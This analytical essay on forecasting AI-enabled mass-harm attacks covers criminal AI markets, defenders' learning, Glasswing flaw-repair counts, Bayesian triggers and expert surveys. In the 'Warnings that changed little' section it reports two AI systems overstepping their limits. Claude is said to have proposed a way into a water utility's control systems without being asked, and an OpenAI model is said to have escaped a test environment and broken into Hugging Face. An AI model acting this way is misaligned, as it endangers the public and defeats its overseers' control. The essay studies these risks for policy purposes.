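Advertisements are nearly useless for judging how reliable criminal AI tools are. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, found voice bots for phone fraud on sale with positive reviews, but sellers can write their own reviews. Test purchases are better evidence, and researchers can use them to track whether quality is improving by giving each year's products the same harmless tasks.

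Counts of listings can also mislead, because sellers move to other markets when one closes. BlackOps, a marketplace that opened in July 2025 soon after Archetyp closed, listed 41,942 items immediately and 63,979 by the end of November. Listings on that site alone grew 53% in a few months, but much of the growth probably came from sellers who had moved. Forum users have also been moving to smaller, invitation-only groups, so a falling count may only mean that the trade is harder to see.

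Buyers' identities matter most for the separate-actors position, but they usually emerge late, through arrests, leaks and seized servers. When police closed the money-laundering service Cryptomixer in November 2025, they seized more than 12 terabytes of data. Records like these could show whether customers of AI resellers also paid for weapons, though administrators increasingly plan to delete their records at the first sign of trouble.

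What sellers refuse to allow is probably the most informative of the four, and the least studied. Archetyp was one of the few dark web markets that allowed fentanyl, which suggests that most administrators will give up some income to avoid trouble. An analyst could record whether AI sellers' rules exclude weapons, attacks on hospitals or particular countries, and whether the sellers enforce them. A newly published ban would suggest that an incident had frightened the sellers. If several markets quietly dropped an old ban at once, that would be a reason to look for the customers who had asked for the change.

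## Allowing for what defenders learn from small attacks

Defenders pass on what they learn from attacks, much as criminal markets pass tools from one attacker to the next. After Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, doctors at a nearby university hospital treated the victims. Nine months later one of those doctors, Nobuo Yanagisawa, saw news of the Tokyo subway attack, recognised the symptoms and sent advice to hospitals in the capital. The Matsumoto attack was a precursor of the Tokyo attack, but what doctors learned from it probably also made the Tokyo attack a little less deadly.

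The inoculation argument generalises from cases like this. Small attacks reveal weaknesses, persuade people to pay for defences and train the people who respond, so each one lowers the risk of a large attack. If the effect is strong, a forecaster who simply scales up from small incidents will overestimate the danger. The argument holds only under four conditions:

- Somebody notices the small attack and understands how it worked.
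- The large attack would use the same weakness.
- Defenders have time to act before the large attack comes.
- The lesson reaches everyone at risk, and not only the victim.

Matsumoto met these conditions for the doctors but not for the police, who spent months suspecting a victim's husband.

### Ten small campaigns

Suppose 1,000 organisations use software with the same weakness and, in response to each small campaign against it, 10% of the organisations still exposed fix it. This leaves 900 exposed after one campaign, 810 after two and about 350 (1,000 × 0.9^10) after ten. An attack that would have hit all 1,000 at the start would then hit about 35% of them.

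The benefit is larger if the attack spreads by itself. Suppose each infected organisation would infect two others if all were exposed. If only 35% are exposed, it infects 0.7 on average, and the outbreak dies out. This also helps protect the organisations that are still exposed, just as vaccination helps protect unvaccinated people.

But the benefit is smaller if the same careful organisations always act. Suppose half of the 1,000 never fix anything, while a fifth of the exposed organisations in the other half act after each campaign. The first campaign still reduces exposure by 10%, but after ten campaigns 55% are still exposed. Each infected organisation then infects 1.1 others, so the outbreak keeps growing. This case is probably more realistic, because a small hospital without security staff tends to fix nothing after any campaign.

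The ten campaigns leave all 1,000 organisations just as exposed to a new weakness as they were before. If the large attack is equally likely to use the old weakness or a new one, the expected exposure is about 67%, even in the version where every organisation learns. Some precautions also help against new weaknesses, though. Backups limit the damage from ransomware however it got in, and a second login check makes a stolen password less useful no matter how it was stolen.

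### What hacking has taught defenders

The history of the internet gives the inoculation argument its best support. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how early worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) did billions of dollars of damage, and how 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs, and rewards for people who reported flaws. Consistent with this account, most of the losses on the insurers' list of cyber catastrophes date from before 2005. Better defences may explain only part of that, because attackers' motives also shifted from mischief to theft, and thieves gain little from crashing every computer.

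Insurance can spread the lessons of attacks to firms that haven't been attacked. From 2020, ransomware caused cyber insurers' highest losses yet, and Henderson and colleagues note that insurers responded by demanding better security, turning away more applicants and raising prices. Firms that wanted cover then had to meet the stricter requirements even if they had never been attacked.

The events of 2017 are harder to reconcile with the argument. In May, the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The attack was front-page news around the world, but when NotPetya exploited the same flaw less than seven weeks later, many companies still had not installed the free fix. NotPetya could also steal passwords and use them to reach computers that did have the fix, so one unpatched machine could be enough to endanger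 a whole network.

AI developers try to learn from the misuse they find. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used its study of 832 banned accounts to retune its classifiers, the automated filters that flag misuse, towards the techniques most common among the riskiest accounts. On its strongest models, the company now blocks prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, as they arrive, and it sends security professionals who need similar help through a verification programme. There is no known hacking on those models, but attackers may have used weaker models or another company's, so this doesn't show how well the filters work. The number of attackers caught before and after a change would show that, but nobody has published it.

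The British cyber agency's view that good practice would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks is reassuring about defences. But if familiar precautions would have worked, the victims had not taken them despite years of earlier attacks, and defenders have little left to learn from one more small attack.

### Project Glasswing

Defenders can learn from an attack only after someone has been attacked. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is an attempt to help them learn beforehand. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, before similar models became widely available.

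Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of the company's announcement. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* (2026) reports that in October the company merged the project with its verification programme into three tiers of access.

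Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
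| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

After seven months, maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It counts only 217 repairs, just 15 of them added since early September, a period in which the list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 217 are entries Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report.

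The trend depends heavily on the choice of count. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard in early September, so the broader count rose by 208 in the same eight weeks that the narrower one rose by 15. Even at 26 repairs a week, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws they had not yet repaired. Some of those reports are mistaken and some repairs go unrecorded, so the true backlog is smaller, but probably not by enough to cut three years to a few months.

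VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The figure is weak evidence either way, because attackers would exploit few of the flaws whether they were unimportant or were dangerous but repaired by defenders first.

Organisations that repair their own code are much quicker. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Customers of its code-scanning tool repaired 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. KIberblick points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products, so the open-source count probably understates the benefit. Outsiders may also be unable to check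 most of the benefit. The security writer Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company withholds details and in effect asks for trust.

To prevent mass harm, repairs most need to reach places where a failure could kill people. A released repair does nothing until the hospital or power company installs it, and Anthropic's count doesn't measure installation. Industrial operators often can't stop their machinery to update it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a programme that brings Claude to defenders of industrial systems through 11 firms. The programme is too new to have shown results.

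### Attackers learn too

Every defence gives attackers information about what defenders can see. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 automated this kind of learning by having AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic also reports that some of the group's programs stopped security updates on the victim's computer, so new defences would not have reached it. These methods defeat defences that recognise a particular program, but they don't help an intruder whose stolen password no longer works.

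Attackers can also learn from repairs. The automated system that Google reported in November found weaknesses to attack by studying newly published ones. So a repair protects users who install it quickly, but leaves others exposed. Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws from the usual 90 days to 30 in January 2027. This will press software makers to work faster, but also leave slow users exposed for longer unless the repairs come faster too.

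Criminals have exploited even the reward schemes that grew out of earlier attacks. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have been paid $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies it had broken into and extorted. The affiliate also appeared to study other people's flaw reports to plan its attacks.

Account bans teach attackers little and often disrupt them only briefly, because some banned operators have returned within days. An operator who works for 30 days before each ban and returns three days after it would be active 91% of the time. If the developer noticed after one day, the figure would fall to 25%. Faster detection therefore matters more than the ban itself, and the number of bans doesn't measure detection speed.

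### Warnings that changed little

The inoculation argument depends on people acting on what they notice. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists AI hacking incidents that policymakers mostly ignored. The Chinese campaign GTG-1002 made front pages in November 2025, but the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that it believes AI ran from start to finish, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

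The most serious case on the list is a set of break-ins at nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used both Claude and ChatGPT, and AI did about 75% of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of taxpayers and victims of domestic violence. Dragos, an industrial security company, found that the attacker also reached a large municipal water utility. The attacker had not planned to interfere with its machinery, but Claude identified the control systems as a valuable target and drew up a way in without being asked. The attempt failed, and the near miss drew little attention, although it is one of the most informative incidents on record.

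The same essay contrasts this with what happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 3 August, the leaders of a congressional subcommittee had summoned OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general had demanded that the company preserve its records. The essay suggests that officials listened because OpenAI itself announced the incident and stressed its importance, whereas details of the Mexican case came from little-known security firms. That is plausible, but officials may also have responded because OpenAI was an obvious party to hold responsible, while nobody had publicly identified the Mexican attacker. A footnote in the essay adds that OpenAI's model had created a new exploit, which made the incident more serious technically.

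Politicians are also not the only people who learn from small attacks. Engineers can fix a weakness without a legislative hearing, and Anthropic changed its detection systems after cases that politicians in Washington forgot. Political neglect matters most where protection depends on public money, as it does for town water supplies. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a counterterrorism veteran observes that people tend to take warning signs seriously only after a catastrophe makes their meaning clear.

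Repeated warnings can also wear people out. There is little direct evidence of public fatigue about AI misuse, but good evidence of fatigue among the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Several told Anthropic in May that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they did not describe security flaws. Since 26 October the project has required reports of low and medium severity to be made in public, citing an "avalanche" of submissions from all sources.

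Poor severity labels make this worse. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. Even if Claude gave those ratings to every flaw that the maintainers considered severe, only 56% of the reports it rated that way would be severe, compared with 51% of all reports. A maintainer with time to read one report in three would gain almost nothing from reading the highly rated ones first.

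### How long defenders have

Researchers use the term "societal adaptation" for changes that reduce the harm from an existing AI ability without trying to stop it from spreading. The time to adapt starts when the first developer has a dangerous ability and runs out as the ability reaches everyone, including people whom no developer monitors. For hacking, a Russian study of criminal AI tools estimated the gap between closed and open models at 5 to 13 months. Kapoor and Narayanan put it at a few months at most.

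Suppose defenders repair 10% of the remaining weaknesses each month. After five months 59% remain, and after 13 months 25%, so the length of the window matters a lot. At the rate maintainers have repaired the open-source flaws in Glasswing, roughly 2% a month, 78% would remain after 13 months. That estimate is too pessimistic, because Anthropic reported many of the flaws only recently, but the true rate would have to be several times higher to repair most of them in time.

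Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour many layers of protection over relying on keeping the models out of the wrong hands. In the earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan compared limits on the spread of AI to a dam, which does more damage when it breaks if nobody downstream has prepared. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, which can't afford it themselves.

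Money may be less scarce than the word "neglected" suggests. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. But committing money doesn't by itself protect a hospital, and a donor can't order a water company to replace its equipment.

The journalist Derek Thompson doubts that ordinary adaptation is enough. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his objection, AI differs from earlier technologies because it acquires abilities that even its developers don't expect, which justifies extraordinary measures such as limits on what companies may release. They reply that such limits are costly to enforce and delay the problem by only a few months.

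A few months can be valuable, however. In the example above, eight extra months cut the remaining weaknesses from 59% to 25%. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They allow that restricting access may help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how many months restrictions can gain and how serious their drawbacks are, and each side's remedy makes the other's more effective.

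Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of how technology spreads is a stronger reason to worry about whether defenders will have enough time. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, finds that fields where safety matters adopt AI decades after it is invented. Its example is a tool for predicting sepsis that tested well but, in hospitals, missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Hospitals and utilities have good reasons to be slow, but they are also the organisations that most need AI-assisted defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't face the same delay. If they are right about how slowly organisations change, the places where an attack could kill people will be late to become resilient.

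Forecasters could at least measure how prepared a country is. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators of a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope and its capacity to adapt. For hacking, useful indicators would include how quickly hospitals install urgent security updates and how often they practise working without computers. Both would change the forecast more than another year's count of fraud cases.

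### Whether fraud filters protect against disease

Most defences against everyday AI misuse do nothing against a biological attack. A bank's fraud filter looks for odd payments, and an email filter looks for deceptive messages, but someone growing a pathogen need not produce either. AI companies can obstruct someone planning a biological attack as well as a thief by checking identities, recognising banned users who return and sharing cases with rival developers. However, these measures only restrict advice from monitored models, and an attacker can seek that advice elsewhere.

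The inoculation argument has a deeper problem in biology, which lacks the small attacks it depends on. Hackers attack computers every day, which gives defenders constant practice, but biological attacks have been so few that defenders have to imagine them. Demonstrations are one substitute. TIME describes how a specialist named Casagrande showed officials a container of test tubes whose contents, properly assembled, could cause a pandemic, and told them that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Such a demonstration can persuade officials that a danger exists, but it doesn't test hospitals or vaccine supplies.

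Kapoor and Narayanan recommend defences at the physical steps of an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These work whether or not the attacker used AI. They also take longer to build than a software filter, so waiting for a small attack to justify them would leave too little time to build them.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the nearest thing to a test of the inoculation argument, and they led the American government to spend heavily on defence, as the argument predicts. The Postal Service installed anthrax detectors in its sorting plants. From 2003 a programme called BioWatch placed air samplers in more than 30 cities, and in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs for attacks of this kind.

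The money's effect is much less clear. Nobody has since killed anyone with anthrax sent through the American post, but nobody is known to have done so before 2001 either, so the lack of later deaths is little evidence that the detectors work. By 2014 the BioWatch samplers had raised about 150 alarms, none of them caused by an attack. The national stockpile spent heavily on anthrax vaccine, but it had not replaced most of the masks it handed out in the 2009 flu pandemic, and it ran short when Covid-19 arrived. Anthrax vaccine could not protect people from a new virus, just as repairing one weakness does not protect against another. The laboratories and emergency plans that the government paid for at the same time, by contrast, could help in any outbreak.

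The response also had a drawback that few people considered at the time. The US government funded many more high-security laboratories and trained many more people to handle dangerous agents. The FBI's suspect was himself a biodefence researcher, so the programme meant to prevent another such attack also gave more people the means to carry one out.

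## Turning the evidence into a forecast and a set of triggers

The American government bought its anthrax defences after an attack. To prepare before one, officials need an estimate of how likely an AI-enabled mass-harm attack is and a rule for when to act. The simplest evidence for the estimate is the record since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Public sources show no attack in that time that depended on AI and crossed the mass-harm line.

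### How little a clean record proves

The count of zero depends on which attacks are considered AI-enabled. The Czech news report *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (Novinky.cz) gives Tech Against Terrorism's count of more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, with more than 70 deaths in total. A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people, and the New Delhi explosion killed at least a dozen, so neither reaches the mass-harm threshold. But *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat operations. In September 2025 the group killed about 60 people in the Nigerian village of Darul Jamal, and nobody outside the group knows whether it used a chatbot to help plan the raid.

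Financial damage raises the same question. The attacks on MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CDK Global each cost about a billion dollars or more, and all three came after ChatGPT's release. No public evidence shows that AI played a material part, but investigators may not have looked for it.

A result from the first half of 2026 is somewhat more reassuring. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. A two-hour outage would have counted, and the organisers found no qualifying attack. However, the question excluded attacks by criminals and required investigators to name a state and report the use of AI.

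Even a certain zero would prove little. If attacks arrive at random at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4r). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−4r) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / 4 ≈ 0.75 attacks a year

At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the next year would be 53%. Bringing the bound down to 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack. Assuming a constant rate is also generous, because AI agents only began to carry out most of a break-in in 2025. Counting only the 15 months since September 2025 raises the bound to 2.4 attacks a year.

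The true rate of attacks that depend on AI is probably far below the bound, but the record doesn't show how far. Four years without such an attack has a 96% chance if the rate is 1% a year and an 82% chance if it is 5%, so the record favours the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The starting estimate has to come from other sources, such as longer records or expert judgement.

### Updating on one signal, and on two

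Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1% chance of an attack in the coming year and then sees a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3:

- odds before the signal = 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101
- odds after the signal = 0.0101 × 3 ≈ 0.0303
- chance after the signal = 0.0303 / 1.0303 ≈ 2.9%

The signal nearly triples the chance of an attack, but an attack remains very unlikely. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the chance to 8.3%.

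Signals often share a cause, however, as when two companies report the same banned accounts. Suppose each of two signals appears 60% of the time when an attack is coming and 20% of the time when none is, so either signal alone triples the odds of an attack. Once the first has appeared, the second follows 90% of the time if an attack is coming and 80% of the time if not. The second signal then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

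| Evidence | Combined ratio | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 3 | 2.9% |
| Two signals with a shared cause | 3.4 | 3.3% |
| The same two signals, wrongly treated as independent | 9 | 8.3% |
| Five reports of one event, wrongly treated as independent | 243 | 71% |

A forecaster who multiplies the likelihood ratios of several reports based on the same evidence can conclude from one modest piece of news that an attack is nearly certain. The best protection is to trace each report to its original evidence before assigning it a ratio.

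The forecasters on Parry and colleagues' panel made an update of this kind after learning the results of the laboratory trial. Their median outbreak forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a ratio of about 0.67. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The middle half of the original panel's starting estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread, so the choice of starting point mattered much more than the new evidence.

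### Scenario models

The main alternative to counting incidents is to split an attack into parts and estimate how AI changes each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form:

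expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of several factors, as in the chain model. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, using case histories, industry statistics and one expert's review of each model. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking tests, Cybench (40 competition puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

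Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms. They used a Delphi process, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and answer again. For each factor and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single number.

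Experts' time is expensive, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the other eight scenarios by playing five invented experts. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimates gave an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' did.

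The models showed a higher risk with late-2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained the rise. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, AI seemed to lower the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline. The second reason is a serious problem for forecasts of mass harm. If an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $50 million, the average is $5.9 million. An estimator who writes down "$2 million" has doubled the usual loss but cut the average by two thirds, because the estimate leaves out the rare $50 million loss.

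Multiplying the factors also compounds errors. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, total damage rises fivefold (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1). If AI has no effect but experts overestimate each factor by half, the model shows the same fivefold rise. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the method more favourably, calling its outputs actionable and useful for finding the bottleneck steps where defences would help most. Finding bottlenecks is the better use because it depends on comparing steps, and an error that affects every step equally doesn't change their order.

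The models also measure expected yearly damage, which doesn't distinguish many small losses from one very large one. Two GovAI reports address large events directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the main bottleneck for attacks like NotPetya as a rare kind of exploit that spreads without any action by the victim. In a small pilot survey, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled if AI made the ability to develop such exploits widely available. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The report equates the rise with 12,000 extra expected deaths a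 year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

Every scenario model needs an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats additional attacks as a fraction of the existing number, but warns that the number of attacks may come to depend on AI capability instead of the number of attackers. If one person can run hundreds of agents, past counts of attackers will be a poor guide. Scaling from the existing number is least reliable for biology, where that number is close to zero and would stay there even after a large percentage increase.

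### What experts and forecasters expect

Surveys of experts and forecasters provide another starting point, but their questions differ so much that the answers can't be averaged. The broadest recent one is *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

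| Survey | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Medians: experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 | Means: 21% on current practice, 12% with pragmatic safeguards |
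| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, as a yearly risk in 2028 | Median expert: 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI passes a test of virology skill |

The 62% figure covers accidents as well as attacks. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and ranked deliberate weaponisation lower. If such an event happens, the median expert gives a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 15% chance by then, or 3 to 4% a year.

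That is hard to reconcile with the 21% from Saeri and colleagues. Their question covers only deliberate use and sets a far higher death toll, so the answer should be lower. Part of the gap probably comes from reporting means, which a few very high estimates can raise a lot. If four experts say 5% and a fifth says 85%, the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. The category of catastrophic harm also includes damage to democracy and other losses that nobody can count, and each expert may have imagined a different harm.

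The biological survey shows why conditional forecasts need follow-up. Its experts expected the risk to rise fivefold, to 1.5%, once AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study, reports that the experts had underestimated what AI could already do. Models had probably met the condition by mid-2025, but the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later still gave a median of 0.3%. The panels were different and answered slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But a forecaster who says "1.5% if this happens" should either raise the estimate to 1.5% when it does or explain what was wrong with the condition.

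### Separate forecasts for separate harms

A single probability of AI-enabled mass harm would mix events with very different causes, so the forecast should have at least three parts.

For financial damage, the three billion-dollar attacks between 2020 and 2024 imply a rate of 0.6 a year, though a sample of three is consistent with anything from about 0.1 to 1.8. If AI does a material part of the work in half of such attacks in 2027, the rate of AI-assisted attacks is 0.3 a year, and the chance of at least one that year is 26%. If every serious criminal uses AI, the chance rises to 45%, even if AI causes no extra attacks. A billion-dollar AI-assisted attack would therefore be weak evidence of uplift. A rise in the total number of billion-dollar attacks, with or without AI, would be much better evidence.

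Conventional violence raises the same problem of definition. Historically, two to three attacks a year have killed 50 or more people, and many of those attacks took place in wars. Because most people use chatbots, some future attackers will have consulted one. An attack of that size in which AI played some part is therefore likely within a few years, if one hasn't already happened. An attack that would have failed without AI is much less likely, and investigators would find it hard to prove that AI was necessary.

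Published median estimates of the annual chance that a biological attack or accidental release kills 100,000 people or more range from 0.2% to 1.5%. These estimates rest almost entirely on judgement. There is no comparable published forecast for smaller chemical attacks that still meet the threshold for mass harm, which is a serious gap because past attackers have come closest to mass harm with chemical attacks.

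The same distinction applies to the electricity grid. A report summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page defines a catastrophic attack on the American grid as a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A far smaller blackout could do a billion dollars of damage, so small attacks on utilities are better evidence about the risk of crossing the mass-harm line than about the risk of a national collapse.

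### Waiting for incidents or testing for capability

A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that ties a stated observation to a stated action. It can be based on past incidents or on tests of what a model can do. Incident triggers use evidence about real attackers, including their motives and failures, but someone may have to suffer harm first. Capability triggers can prompt action before any incident, but a test leaves out the attacker's skill, materials and intent.

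To examine incident triggers, Gomez and colleagues applied an eight-part set of criteria to ten incidents and compared the results with the rules in force in April 2026. Five incidents qualified for international escalation, including the Chinese campaign GTG-1002. Two led to a lower-level alert and three to no action.

The discarded cases are the most useful for a forecaster. One was the alleged ricin plot in India, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. In another, OpenAI allegedly flagged a user's violent conversations but did not alert the authorities before that person carried out a school shooting. This appears to be the Tumbler Ridge case. According to Novinky.cz, OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months before the shooting. The criteria excluded the school shooting case because AI had not caused the attack. That makes sense for a register of harm that AI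 causes, but it leaves out the kind of warning that chat logs can provide.

Gomez and colleagues mainly criticize existing law for mostly requiring reports only after harm is confirmed. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, the files needed to run it, only after death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft within hours and never learn what the thief did next. They contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of a single case of smallpox. Their own criteria call for escalating three events even when no harm has occurred: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of weights, and loss of control over a model.

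The smallpox comparison works well for stolen weights, because a theft either happened or didn't. It works less well for help with weapons, because no laboratory test can distinguish a dangerous answer from one in a textbook. Escalating every conversation about poisons to the international level would make the serious ones hard to find. The ten incidents also can't show how often the criteria would raise false alarms, since all of them were serious enough to attract attention.

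Which incidents must be reported matters more than how quickly. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, while California allows 15 days. California's deadline is 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any of these deadlines would have helped in a case like Aum Shinrikyo, where police had evidence of sarin months before the Tokyo attack, but none would stop an intruder who takes over a company's cloud systems in three hours. Most of the intrusions Anthropic has disclosed would probably not have been reportable, because they led to theft but no known death, injury or physical damage.

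Gomez and colleagues suggest handling small, frequent harms the way banks handle fraud, by setting a normal range and responding to abnormal changes. If a developer finds an average of ten serious weapons requests a month, and they arrive independently, a month with 20 or more would occur by chance about once in 24 years. Real requests come in clusters, for example after a news story, so the developer would have to set a higher threshold or have an analyst check for a common cause before responding.

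Many developers' safety policies use capability triggers, which require certain safeguards if a test shows a certain ability. Murray and colleagues object that such rules don't measure risk, so nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the safeguard is enough. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers use test results to price coverage.

A test also has to trigger action early enough. If defenders need a year to prepare for models that can complete 100-hour tasks, and task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they must start when models can complete ten-hour tasks. Waiting until models can complete 100-hour tasks would leave no time to prepare. But an early trigger brings more false alarms, as the gap between written biology tests and the Active Site trial suggests. A sensible compromise is to start with measures that are easy to carry out and reverse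 after the first test, such as tighter monitoring and a realistic trial, and reserve more burdensome ones for when the trial confirms the danger.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. Triggers should be falsifiable too, and each should have a review date so that analysts give less weight to a signal that keeps appearing without an attack following it.

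### Signals and responses

| Signal | Likely direction | How it could mislead | Response it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI-run break-ins | Up slightly for financial mass harm, almost unchanged for mass killing | Better detection, or several reports of one event | Share technical traces and speed up repairs |
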